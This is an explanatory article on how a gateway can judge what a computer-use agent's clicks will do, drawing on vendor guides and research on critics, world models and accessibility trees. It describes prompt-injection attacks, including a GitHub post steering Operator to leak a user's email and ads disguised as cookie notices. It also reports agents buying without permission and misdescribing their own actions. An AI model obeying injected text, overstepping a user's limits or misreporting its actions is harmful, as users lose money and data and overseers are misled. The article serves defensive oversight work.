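# How a gateway can tell what a computer-use agent's clicks and keystrokes will do

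## What does a gateway see when an agent clicks?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software much as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Developers use these agents when they can't control a program any other way. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows as typical cases, because many of them have no public API (an interface through which other programs can send commands).

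The user or employer of a computer-use agent may put a gateway in front of the computer to enforce a rule such as "do not buy anything". A gateway is a component outside the model that every action must pass through, and it can allow the action, block it or ask a person. But the gateway receives an event like "left click at (892, 639)", which doesn't show whether the point holds a tab, a link or a button that pays an invoice.

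### The agent loop

Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, describes a cycle of four steps. The application that runs the agent sends the model the user's task and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click. The application executes the action in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops proposing actions or the application reaches a limit on the number of turns.

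The model does not operate the computer directly. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, the developer's application translates each request into mouse and keyboard input. In OpenAI's version, a call from the model has the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing the call. The requested action has not yet been carried out, so a gateway can still stop it.

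The set of events is small. OpenAI's tool has nine: click, double click, drag, move, scroll, keypress, type, wait and screenshot. Anthropic's has 17, including separate events for pressing and releasing the mouse button and one that zooms into part of the screen. Google lists 20 for browsers, 17 for desktops and 10 for phones. Nearly all of these events specify only a position, a key or some text. Google's "navigate" event is an exception because it includes a web address. Anthropic's left click may omit the coordinates, in which case the click lands wherever the cursor already is. The gateway then needs a record of earlier mouse movements to work out where the click will land.

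Where an event does include a position, the coordinates depend on the vendor. Take a screen 1440 pixels wide and 900 high. Google's models give positions on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction. Google's sample code divides each number by 1000, multiplies it by the screen's width or height, and drops any fraction, so a proposed click at (620, 710) becomes (892, 639) in pixels. Claude gives positions in the pixels of the screenshot it received. Anthropic's sample code shrinks a screenshot of this size to about 94% to fit the model's image limits, so Claude would propose the same click at roughly (840, 602). An OpenAI model with a full-size screenshot would give (892, 639). A gateway must identify which of these systems a click uses before it can compare the click with anything on the screen.

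Google's events also have an "intent" field, in which the model describes the purpose of its own action. The guide's example is "Click the search box to type the destination". The application that executes the click does nothing with this description except print it in a log.

### Why every action has to pass

The gateway belongs between the proposal of an action and its execution because, as OpenAI advises developers, "The model's request to act is not user permission." When the gateway refers an action to a person, it can ask for a confirmation, where the person approves the action and the agent performs it, or a takeover, where the person performs the step and the agent then resumes.

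Checking only the events that look dangerous does not work well, because an agent can usually reach the same place by another route. In a preliminary experiment reported in *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a browser agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, so it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. They consider it infeasible to list and block every sequence of actions that leads to the same page.

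Vendors' interfaces also let a model return several actions at once. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request in one response. Anthropic advises applications that ask for human confirmation to do so before each action runs, since one batch may complete a multistep action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write a short program to operate the interface. The gateway then receives a script with loops and conditions instead of a click. It can approve the script as a whole, but a single script can perform many actions, some of which depend on what the screen shows partway through. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions in the helper functions that the script calls and in the environment that runs it. A gateway must also operate at that level if every action is to pass through it.

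### The semantic gap

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who study defences for computer-use agents, contrast the click(x, y) tool these agents use with functions such as send_email(to, subject, body), which some other agents use.

A rule for the email function is easy to write. A company could allow a message only if every address in the "to" field ends in the company's own domain, and the gateway could check this by reading the field. The rule would still work if the email program were redesigned, because it refers to the recipient and not to the look of the window. A click has no such field, and Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click can log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at the coordinates.

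Suppose a company bans clicks at (892, 639) because the button there buys something. If the page scrolls by 60 pixels, the button moves and the ban no longer covers it. On the next page, the ban may block a harmless link. Many sites also rearrange their contents when the window narrows or the resolution changes, so no fixed formula can convert the button's old coordinates to its new ones. This is the semantic gap, the difference between the level at which people state a rule ("do not buy anything") and the level at which actions arrive ("click at x, y"). Because of this gap, Meng and colleagues call a rule that permits clicks only at (246, 1023) nonsensical.

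A gateway can do little with the event alone, as sample code from the vendors shows. Anthropic's example validity check for clicks tests whether the point lies within a 1024-by-768-pixel display. That catches a malformed coordinate but lets through a click on any button on the screen. The check in OpenAI's parcel-pickup demonstration is much stricter and allows a left click only inside the current outline of one control, "Show pickup details". This check is meaningful because its author also wrote the page, looked up the control in the browser and knew that it only unfolds some text. A gateway on the open web starts without that knowledge.

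### One click, three effects

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to find out what a pair of shoes would cost with delivery, and adds, "Do not buy anything." The agent reaches a shop page on a 1440 by 900 screen and proposes a left click at pixel (892, 639), on a button labelled "Continue". The button opens an order review page for most customers, but places the order for those who have switched on one-click payment.

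The click affects the screen, triggers an operation inside the shop's application and may have a result in the world. These three kinds of effect don't always occur together.

| | Most customers | Customers with one-click payment |
|---|---|---|
| Event at the gateway | Left click at (892, 639) | Left click at (892, 639) |
| Change on the screen | A review page appears | An order confirmation appears |
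| Operation in the application | The shop calculates a total | The shop creates an order and requests payment |
| Result in the world | None | The customer pays and the seller sends the shoes |

The user's rule concerns the bottom row, but the gateway receives the top row, which is identical in both columns. The size of the change on the screen doesn't help either, because opening a menu may fill the display without affecting anything beyond it, while a payment may change one line of text. The next screenshot in the loop would show the confirmation, but only after the shop has received the order.

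An action is consequential if its effect reaches beyond the screen or is hard to undo, such as paying, sending, deleting or granting access. The click on "Continue" is consequential for one customer and not for another, so no list of dangerous events, or even of dangerous buttons, can be right for both unless it also accounts for the customer's settings.

Something similar has apparently happened to a real shopper. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news item about agents that leak data and buy without permission, describes a woman who wanted an agent only to find a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. Instead, the agent completed an order without the usual confirmation step and paid for it with the earlier refund. The item is a brief second-hand account and does not explain how the step was skipped.

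### Three reasons to check

The agent may make a mistake. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how such agents fail, uses the term "grounding error" when the model intends the correct visible target but the click misses it. On the invented shop page, an agent that means to press a "Save for later" link just above the button could hit "Continue" instead. The study also counts failures of judgement, such as following the wrong step of a plan or assuming that a failed action has succeeded. With these errors, the click lands where the agent aimed.

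The agent may also have been deceived by content on the screen. In a prompt injection, untrusted text or images contain something that the agent mistakes for instructions. Meng and colleagues describe a real attack on OpenAI's agent Operator. The user asked it to investigate an issue on the software-hosting site GitHub, where anyone could post. The attacker had posted text there telling the agent to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News and pass it to a site the attacker controlled. Content can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions. Foerster and colleagues built advertisements that look like cookie notices, which an agent will routinely try to dismiss, and the click takes it to the attacker's site.

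Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, put error and deception side by side. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences and can reasonably be read as helping with the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still pass. Three annotators labelled each of 2,264 actions from 558 recorded runs, with high agreement, and classed 1,000 of the actions as misaligned:

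- 562 followed malicious instructions in the content.
- 210 did harm through the agent's own failings.
- 228 were harmless but had nothing to do with the task.

These figures do not measure how often each problem occurs in ordinary use. The researchers kept an attack run only if the attack succeeded, and they inserted many of the agent's own errors into otherwise normal runs because spontaneous errors were too rare to collect. The collection does show that a gateway built only to detect attacks would miss much unwanted behaviour.

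A further reason is that the agent may misdescribe what it is doing. This matters most when a person must approve an action based on little more than the agent's own words. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that users who rely on plausible reasoning may unknowingly authorise harmful actions. They tested three families of phone agents and found that correct reasoning followed by a wrong action was more common than wrong reasoning followed by a correct action. Larger models had smaller gaps between reasoning and action, but even the largest they tested had sizeable ones.

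In an example from *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes that it will tap a visible "+" button and then issues a command to launch an app. For a baseline model with 9 billion parameters, the stated plan matched the action in 83.71% of the steps that automatic rules could judge. Training aimed at the problem raised this to 89.74%. This is a small model on phone tasks, so the rate may well differ in the vendors' flagship products, and many of the mismatches would do no harm. Still, a mismatch in roughly one step out of six is far too many for a gateway that treats the stated intent as a fact about the click.

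The reasons overlap in practice. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that mistakenly put four cartons of 18 eggs into an investor's shopping cart. The investor approved the order by checking out without noticing the eggs. When asked why it had added them, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list, but the list had no such line.

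These cases call for different comparisons, however. A gateway can detect a missed click by comparing the control under the cursor with the agent's stated intent. That comparison won't catch a prompt injection if the deceived agent describes its click accurately, so the gateway has to compare the action with what the user asked for. On the shop page, an agent might write "Open the review page to see the total" in good faith. For the customer with one-click payment, that description is false, even though it matches both the button's label and the user's request. The gateway could detect the problem only if it knew what the button does for this customer.

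A gateway can look in four places to find out what a click will do. The pixels of the screenshot show the button, its label and whatever surrounds it. The interface structure lists the controls with properties such as their role, name and state. It includes the accessibility tree (the description of controls that software exposes to screen readers) and the DOM (a browser's internal tree of the elements on a page). The resulting requests are the network messages and operating system calls through which the application carries out the operation. Declared actions are named operations with typed arguments, such as place_order(items, total), that an application lets the agent call instead of clicking.

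## How much can a gateway learn from the screenshot?

A gateway that has only a screenshot can find the control a click will land on and infer the click's effect from what such controls usually do. To do this, it converts the model's coordinates to pixels, marks or crops the target, reads the target's text, and asks a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) what the click will do.

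### Finding the target

On the 1440 by 900 screen, the point (620, 710) on Google's 0-to-999 grid is 620 ÷ 1000 × 1440 = 892.8 pixels across, which becomes 892, and 710 ÷ 1000 × 900 = 639 pixels down. Dropping the fraction moves the click by less than a pixel. The grid's spacing matters more on a large display. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one grid step is nearly 4 pixels, so a 16-pixel checkbox is only about four steps across.

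Using the wrong scale causes much larger errors. Suppose the "Continue" button on the invented shop page stretches from x = 792 to 992 and from y = 619 to 659, and the "Save for later" link lies just above it, between y = 590 and 614. Claude works from a smaller copy of the screenshot and proposes a click at (840, 602). The application scales this up correctly and clicks "Continue" at (892, 639). But a gateway that doesn't scale the coordinates will check (840, 602) in the full-size screenshot, find "Save for later", and approve the click as harmless, even though the application will click "Continue".

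Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes several ways to get the scale wrong. The interface to Claude silently shrinks any screenshot that exceeds its size limits. On a Mac, a screenshot often has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for mouse clicks, so the screen point (892, 639) appears at (1784, 1278) in the image. If a developer declares a display size that differs from the size of the image, every click is off in a consistent way. The developer can therefore find the mistake easily by drawing the proposed clicks on saved screenshots and checking whether they all miss in the same direction.

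### Asking a model about the target

When a gateway asks a vision-language model about a click at (892, 639), it works better to mark that point on the screenshot than to give the model only the numbers, because models are poor at matching raw coordinates to places in an image. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check an agent's proposed clicks, with a red "X" drawn at the target. The agent completed 25.3% of a set of web tasks with this model's help, but only 20.8% when the model was trained without the mark.

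A crop helps with small print and small controls. Anthropic gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 by 2160 display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is reduced to 1280 by 720. The gateway can avoid this loss by cropping the area around the target from the original image. It also needs the whole screenshot, because a button marked "Delete" may remove a draft or an entire account, and the text that shows which may be in a heading far from the button.

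The gateway must also decide whether to tell the model the agent's stated intent. The intent helps the model detect a missed click, but it can also mislead the model. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent said it would click on the "Sales" menu but gave coordinates on the neighbouring "Catalog" icon. An earlier critic, GUI-Critic-R1, relied on the stated intent and approved the click. To discourage such reliance, Lee and colleagues hid the intent in 30% of their own critic's training examples. Without that step, success on a set of phone tasks fell from 51.5% to 47.1%, though success on the web tasks did not change. A cautious gateway could therefore ask the model what lies under the mark before telling it what the agent meant to click.

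### A critic that sees where the click will land

HiViG, the critic that Lee and colleagues built, carries out the whole method in two steps. Before the agent chooses an action, the critic compares the last two screenshots and updates a short record of what the agent has achieved. After the agent proposes an action, the critic receives the screenshot with the red "X" on it, the user's instruction and the earlier actions. It then identifies the control under the mark, predicts how the screen will change and judges whether the action serves the instruction. An action graded "Good" runs. If the grade is "Bad", the critic identifies the type of error and explains it, and the agent can revise the action.

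The critic is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, trained on 52,000 examples from recorded sessions on websites, phones and desktop computers. Of these, 32,000 trained it to check actions. Half of those showed the correct action, and the other half showed a version that a larger model had deliberately made wrong, using a list of 12 common errors such as narrowly missing a button or typing before selecting a field. For the correct actions, the larger model was given the screenshots from before and after, so the critic learned from changes that had actually occurred. When the larger model predicted the changes instead, the resulting critic raised success on the web tasks to only 20.8%, compared with 25.3% for the normal version.

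Lee and colleagues tested the critic with two agents on three benchmarks. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with critic | Qwen3-VL-32B alone | Qwen3-VL-32B with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArenaLite-v2 (154 web tasks) | 30.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 | 25.3 |
| AndroidLab (138 phone tasks) | 58.0 | 61.6 | 44.2 | 51.5 |
| WindowsAgentArena (145 desktop tasks) | 35.8 | 44.2 | 35.7 | 38.0 |

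Most of the improvement on the web tasks came from the record of progress. For Gemini 3 Flash, the record alone raised the success rate from 30.5% to 42.9%, while the check of each action alone raised it to 35.1%. A gateway would use the check, which adds more time to each step than the record does. With the Qwen agent, the average step took 8.2 seconds without any critic, 15.2 with the check and 17.4 with both.

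An untrained critic may be worse than none. Lee and colleagues also prompted the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B to criticise Gemini's actions, and success on the web tasks fell to 26.6%. Success fell to 22.1% with GUI-Critic-R1, which its developers had trained for phones.

HiViG would need some changes before it could serve as a gateway. It checks only once per step, so a revised action runs unchecked. Its training labels are also uncertain. When three of the researchers looked at 50 pairs of correct and spoiled actions without knowing which was which, their majority choice matched the label only 72.3% of the time. Task success is also an indirect measure for a gateway, since it doesn't show how many harmful clicks got through or how many good ones the critic stopped.

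*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) measures a similar critic more directly. On a sample of 200 steps, the critic agreed with human experts 88.7% of the time about whether a proposed action was reasonable. A second critic, which also saw the next screenshot, agreed with them 90.6% of the time about whether the action had worked. The two critics answered different questions, so the gap does not show exactly how much the extra screenshot helped. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends checking after execution by default, because the checker can then see the real result instead of predicting it. This is sensible for an agent that can go back and try again, but a gateway that waits for the next screenshot can't stop a payment.

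### SafePred and longer-term risks

This kind of critic mainly considers the next screen, but some actions look harmless there and cause trouble later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

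SafePred tries to foresee such results with a world model, a model that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Here the world model is a large language model with a detailed prompt. It works as follows:

1. Before the task begins, a language model turns written safety policies into a list of rules. One general rule requires every action to serve the user's task.
2. For each proposed action, the world model receives a description of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
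3. The world model writes two predictions. One describes the immediate change on the screen, and the other describes the effect on the rest of the task, including anything that would be hard to undo.
4. It lists the rules that the action would break, and the system assigns a risk score. In the published examples, an action runs if its score is no higher than 0.7. Otherwise the system blocks it, explains the problem and has the agent revise its plan and propose something else.

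In one example, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password" when the computer asked for one. The action scored 0.8, and SafePred blocked it. The agent then stopped at the password prompt and waited for the user.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and used the larger Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of risky desktop tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0%, and task success rose from 22.0% to 35.0%. On WASP, which tests web agents with prompt injections, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and success from 63.1% to 97.6%. The best competing guardrail tested, which judged actions without predicting their results, reached 93.0% compliance on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP.

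These results probably overstate how well the method works. The rules for each benchmark came from the paper that introduced it, so SafePred had advance information about the kinds of harm to expect. A company's own rules might not fit its problems as closely. Chen and colleagues found that vague rules were a main cause of failure, as was treating suspicious text on the screen as dangerous even when the agent was not obeying it.

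False alarms could also be a nuisance. In a separate test on recorded steps from WASP, SafePred classified 90.6% of actions correctly and flagged 4.5% of the safe ones as unsafe. If such errors were independent, about half of harmless 15-step tasks would trigger at least one false alarm. On OS-Harm, an agent with SafePred used 86% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than one without it, and average latency roughly tripled. A smaller world model, with 8 billion parameters, was slightly faster, but compliance was 94.0% and task success only 23.0%, even though its training examples came from OS-Harm.

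SafePred also relies on more than pixels, since its description of the screen comes from the accessibility tree. A gateway with only a screenshot would first have to produce a similar description from the image, and any mistake in that description would carry over into the prediction. Other world models don't use the tree. *SeerGuard* (2026), a safety framework for phone agents, distinguishes between those that describe the next screen in words and those that predict its pixels.

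*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, a later study by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), casts doubt on how much the predictions themselves contribute. It tested guardrails modelled on SafePred with four newer agents, using digital workflows and household tasks rather than mouse clicks. In the workflows, blocking actions based on predictions raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but it lowered task completion for three of them and used 6.3 times as many tokens. The results on household tasks were mixed. When the agents could consult the predictions but could also ignore them, two of the four became less safe in the workflows.

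Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions for one agent. Replacing their content with irrelevant text raised the safety score slightly. Reversing the predictions raised it further, to 90.1, but task completion fell sharply to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score is not good evidence that a guardrail can predict what actions will do. They also tested the predictions on recorded sessions and found that models often missed risky steps, especially those further ahead. These misses had little effect on overall accuracy because most steps were safe.

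### Why the method works on any software

Screenshots have the advantage of being available for every program with a visual interface. When an agent works through a remote desktop, its computer receives a stream of images and sends back mouse and keyboard events. The buttons exist as separate objects only on the remote machine. Similarly, canvas applications in the browser, such as some online drawing tools and maps, draw their controls onto a single page element, so a hit test (asking the browser which element lies at a point) may return the whole canvas instead of the button. In both cases, the screenshot still shows the button's label.

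HiViG shows that one critic can work on very different systems. Lee and colleagues used it on websites, Android apps and Windows programs without access to their internal structure, and it helped on all three.

The operating system draws some web pages' dropdown menus outside the page, and Anthropic warns that a screenshot of the page alone leaves them out. A gateway can include them by capturing the entire screen.

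### What the pixels leave out

Even a perfect reading of the screen may not be enough to predict what a click will do, because the effect can depend on something that isn't displayed. A "Paste" button looks the same whether the clipboard contains a shopping list or a password. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) measures this problem with 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps. In each pair, the screen and the next action are identical, but the results differ because of hidden information, such as a file's location, the clipboard's contents, the order of a list or the state of a timer.

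Neither of two world models that received only the current screen and the action got both halves of any pair right. A larger model would have the same problem, because if it gives one answer for each input, that answer must be wrong for at least one half of every pair. According to the study, the lowest average error that a shared prediction can achieve equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of possible results, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are the same. When the two results are equally likely and completely different, the best prediction is 50-50, and the screen is missing exactly one bit of information.

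Earlier screens can sometimes supply the missing information. The researchers trained a small model to infer the hidden information from the session's history, and with its help the two world models got about 80% of the pairs right. Giving the world models the full history instead helped much less, except with the clipboard. A gateway sees every action, so it could keep such a record, but this works only if the evidence appeared during the session. If a customer switched on one-click payment last year, today's screenshots may not show it.

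Icons are hard to interpret because they have no fixed meaning. Clicking a bin may move a file to a folder from which the user can recover it, or erase it permanently. Clicking a paper aeroplane may send a message or only open a list of recipients. A model can learn what each icon usually does, but this may not be enough for a gateway to predict what the icon will do in a particular program.

Content can also imitate controls. A photograph of a button may have the same pixels as a real button, and Foerster and colleagues exploited this by building advertisements disguised as cookie notices. Harmless-looking additions can also draw an agent away from the right control. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, added ordinary interface icons to screenshots and recorded where models clicked. After a planted icon had misled a model, the model clicked that icon in over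 15% of later trials, compared with less than 1% for icons placed at random. These models had to choose where to click. A critic has the easier task of examining a point that is already marked, but it relies on the same kind of vision and may share some of the same weaknesses.

### What the screenshot says about "Continue"

On the shop page, a gateway that scales coordinates correctly can tell that (892, 639) is on the button labelled "Continue", not "Save for later". It can read the basket, the delivery address and any nearby prices, and recognise the page as part of a checkout. It can also confirm that the click matches the agent's stated intention to "open the review page to see the total". If there is small print beside the button explaining that clicking places the order, the gateway can read that too.

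If there is no such text, the screenshot is the same for customers with and without one-click payment. If one customer in twenty has one-click payment, the best prediction from the pixels is a 5% chance of a purchase for every customer. A critic that reports only the most likely result would predict a review page and approve the click for everyone, including the one customer in twenty for whom it breaks the rule "do not buy anything".

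The gateway could instead treat every unclear checkout button as a possible purchase and ask the user. Nineteen customers would then answer a question about a click that only opens a review page. The user sees the same button as the gateway, but may remember switching on one-click payment.

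## What do the accessibility tree and the page's code add?

The "Continue" button has an entry in the accessibility tree and, because it is on a web page, another in the DOM. A gateway can use a hit test to find the entry for the control at (892, 639). The entry gives the control's type and name, so the gateway doesn't have to interpret an image to get them. In a browser, the entry can also show where a link leads or where a form sends its data.

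### Finding the control at a point

The browser's hit-test function, elementFromPoint, returns the topmost element at a given point, according to *Document* in MDN's web developer reference. It measures from the top-left corner of the visible page, not of the screen. Suppose the browser fills the 1440 by 900 screen and its toolbars take up the top 88 pixels. To find "Continue", which is at (892, 639) on the screen, the gateway has to pass the function (892, 551). If it passes (892, 639), it gets whatever lies 88 pixels further down.

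The function skips any element that the page has made transparent to the mouse and returns the one underneath, which is the one a real click would reach. Embedded pages require another step. Shops often place a payment company's card form in a frame, and a hit test on the shop's page returns only the frame, not the button inside it. The gateway has to repeat the test within the frame, using coordinates measured from the frame's own corner. A script on the shop's page can't do this if the frame comes from another site, but a gateway connected to the browser's debugging interface can.

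In UI Automation, the Windows accessibility system, the ElementFromPoint function takes desktop coordinates and returns the element there. Microsoft warns that the function returns an error if the element disappears before the call finishes, and suggests trying again. The macOS equivalent is AXUIElementCopyElementAtPosition. TeamDev's *public class AXUIElement*, which documents a Java version of the function, explains that the position is measured from the top left of the screen. If windows overlap, the function returns an element from the top one.

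On both macOS and Windows, the application's own code helps determine which element is returned for a point on the screen. Apple's *Hit-Testing and Keyboard Focus*, an older guide for developers, explains that the Mac first finds an object that contains the point. That object passes the request to whichever of its children contains the point, and so on until the request reaches an object with no children, which returns itself. On Windows, Microsoft tells developers to return the element that would receive mouse input at that point, but a badly written or malicious program can return a different one.

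The element at the bottom of the tree is often not the control itself. The word "Continue" may be a separate piece of text inside the button, so the gateway has to move up the tree until it reaches something clickable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, did this for about 26,200 taps that people made while carrying out tasks in Android apps. In 43.71% of the taps, the element hit was not clickable but was inside one that was. In another 18.42%, neither the element nor anything containing it was marked as clickable. A gateway that ignored clicks on "non-clickable" elements would miss many real actions.

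### A record for "Continue"

A typical record contains a role, a name, a state and a list of supported actions. Apple's *Accessibility Objects and the Accessibility Hierarchy*, another older guide, explains these for the Mac. The role is the type of control, such as a button or a text field. The name comes from the visible title if there is one. A button that shows only a printer icon needs a written description such as "print", because otherwise a screen reader, which reads the interface aloud to blind people, can announce it only as "button". The state includes whether the control is enabled and, for a text field, what it contains.

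The list of actions usually shows how a control can be operated, but not what effect that will have. A Print button, for example, supports the action "press", not "print". The guide lists nine standard actions, most of which stand for a simple operation such as clicking the mouse, pressing Enter or moving a slider up. "Delete" does identify its effect, but it is meant for items that a user would otherwise drag to somewhere like the Trash. Windows has a similar scheme, described in Microsoft's *UI Automation Control Patterns Overview*, in which a button has the pattern "Invoke". This shows that a program can activate the button, but not what will happen next.

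Browsers add information that matters more to a gateway. A link has an address. A form has an address too, along with a method, which is usually GET or POST. Sites normally use GET to fetch a page and POST to submit data that may change something, although nothing forces them to follow this convention. An individual button can override the method and address of its form, so the gateway has to check the button first. For "Continue", it might put together this record:

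| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Role | Button |
| Accessible name | Continue |
| State | Enabled |
| Supported action | Press |
| Form method | POST |
| Form address | /checkout/continue, on the shop's own site |

To enforce "do not buy anything", the gateway could go through the following rules and stop at the first one that fits:

1. Block the click if the control's name contains "buy", "pay" or "place order".
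2. Ask the user if the control submits a form by POST to an address containing "checkout", "order" or "payment".
3. Allow the click if the control is a link to another page on the same site.
4. Send anything else to a vision-language model, along with the screenshot.

The name "Continue" does not match the first rule, but the form matches the second, so the gateway asks the user. The check is very fast, gives the same result for the same record, and uses rules that a company can read and correct. It still works if the page scrolls or the shop changes the button's colour.

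However, these rules would still interrupt all twenty customers to protect the one with one-click payment. The gateway could avoid this if the shop builds the page differently for that customer. The form might have the address /orders/create, or it might include a hidden field such as "one_click = yes", which the browser sends to the shop but doesn't display. With a rule for either of these, the gateway could interrupt only that customer. But if the shop looks up the customer's settings only after it receives the form, all twenty records are identical, just as the screenshots are.

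The record also helps the gateway identify imitation controls. A hit test on a photograph of a button returns an image instead of a button. If an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice is a link, the record contains the address of the advertiser's site, and a button that only closes a notice wouldn't need to link there.

### Tactile and the native press

A desktop agent can use the same records to choose its targets. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes an open-source tool, released in July, that sits between an agent and the computer and works best on a Mac. The tool gathers elements from the accessibility tree and can add lines of text recognised in the screenshot and image regions that contain neither. It converts their positions to one coordinate system and merges items that seem to describe the same target. For example, if the recognised word "Send" overlaps an accessible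 button, the tool merges them into one candidate. The agent receives a ranked list of candidates, each with its source, state, position and available actions.

When the agent chooses a candidate, Tactile uses the control's native press action if it has one. Otherwise it clicks the centre of the recognised text, and if there is no text either, the agent has to work from the image. Tactile then checks the interface again for an expected change, such as a dialog closing. It also keeps a full log of what it found and did. For risky external actions, its policy is to split the work into finding the target, drafting, checking and submitting.

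A native press would make a gateway's job easier because the request would identify a particular button, with no coordinates to convert and no chance of hitting the link next to it. But pressing "Continue" this way runs the same code as clicking it, so the gateway could not predict the result any better.

Liu and colleagues tested Tactile on tasks from macOSWorld, a benchmark for agents on Macs. OpenAI's Codex agent completed 41.1% of the tasks within 100 steps without Tactile and 50.0% with it. The completion rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks whose main controls had useful accessibility information, and from 27.8% to 33.3% on the rest. Judging from the percentages, there were about 150 tasks, so the overall difference is about 13 tasks. The paper gives no estimate of the uncertainty.

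A second test used 96 tasks and four agents. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Agent | Without Tactile | With Tactile available |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| Claude Code | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| OpenCode | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| Goose | 41.7 | 43.8 |

The right-hand column overstates Tactile's benefit because it takes the best result for each task from three settings, one without Tactile and two with it. This score can't be lower than the score without Tactile, and an agent with three attempts would probably do better than an agent with one even if the tool had no effect. Liu and colleagues call this score an upper bound.

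*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, provides cleaner evidence. Its agent can choose between accessibility actions, mouse and keyboard events, and code. With the model GPT-5.4 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agent scored 65.6% with all three. Without the accessibility actions, it scored 62.8% and needed 33 steps per task instead of 29. Removing the screenshots and mouse events instead made no clear difference to the score, although the agent could still use code to get around gaps in the tree.

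Agents differ in how they use such a system. GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility tree, but Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its calls through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Because an agent may not name its target even when it can, a gateway still needs a hit test for ordinary clicks.

In a recorded session in which an agent scheduled a Zoom meeting, Tactile took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds each time it read the tree, much less than the several seconds that the trained visual critic HiViG added to each step. Tactile kept 52 candidates from the first window and 468 once the date picker was open. A gateway that needs only one control can use a hit test instead of reading the whole tree.

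### Controls with no description

A hit test is of limited use if the tree leaves out the control or its name. Standard Mac controls have accessibility built in, according to Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X*, but developers have to add it to controls they design themselves, and many don't.

The best-known figures for websites come from WebAIM, which runs an automated accessibility check on the home pages of the top million sites every year. WebAIM (2026) reports an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. Of these pages, 95.9% have at least one detected failure, and that share has stayed between 94.8% and 98.1% since 2019, according to annual results compiled by Ott (2026).

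These totals make the web look worse for a gateway than it is, because the most common failure, text with too little contrast, doesn't affect a program reading the DOM. The failures that do matter are less common but still widespread. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), a web agency's summary of the latest results, reports that 51% of home pages have at least one unlabelled form field, 46.3% have links with no text, and 30.6% have buttons with no text. When a button has no text, a gateway can still check the address its form submits to, but it has to get the button's meaning from the picture.

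The previous year's edition (WebAIM, 2025) found that 34.2% of form fields lacked a proper label. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors per page, the most of any category it compared. It also found links with ambiguous text, such as "continue", on 13.7% of pages. The survey covered home pages, and automated checks can't find every problem, so its figures are only a rough guide to the checkout pages where a gateway most needs good labels.

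On phones, the gaps are mostly in icons and input fields. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded tasks that researchers use to train and test agents. Of the elements that needed a written description because they showed no text, 42.7% had none. Among input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches, 73% had none, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name. The true gap is somewhat smaller because some of the images counted were decorative. The icons that people tapped were better described than most, but 30% still had no description. In an older collection, from 2017, over 82% of such elements had no description, but it covers a much broader range of apps, so the difference doesn't show how much Android apps have improved.

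There is less evidence about desktop programs. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) found full accessibility support in only 33% of the macOS applications it examined. The results for Tactile suggest that support is better for everyday tasks, since about three-quarters of the macOSWorld tasks had useful accessibility information. Support also varies within a single program. In the video editor CapCut, Tactile could find menus, dialogs and some buttons through the tree, but the timeline and the handles for trimming clips were visible only in the image.

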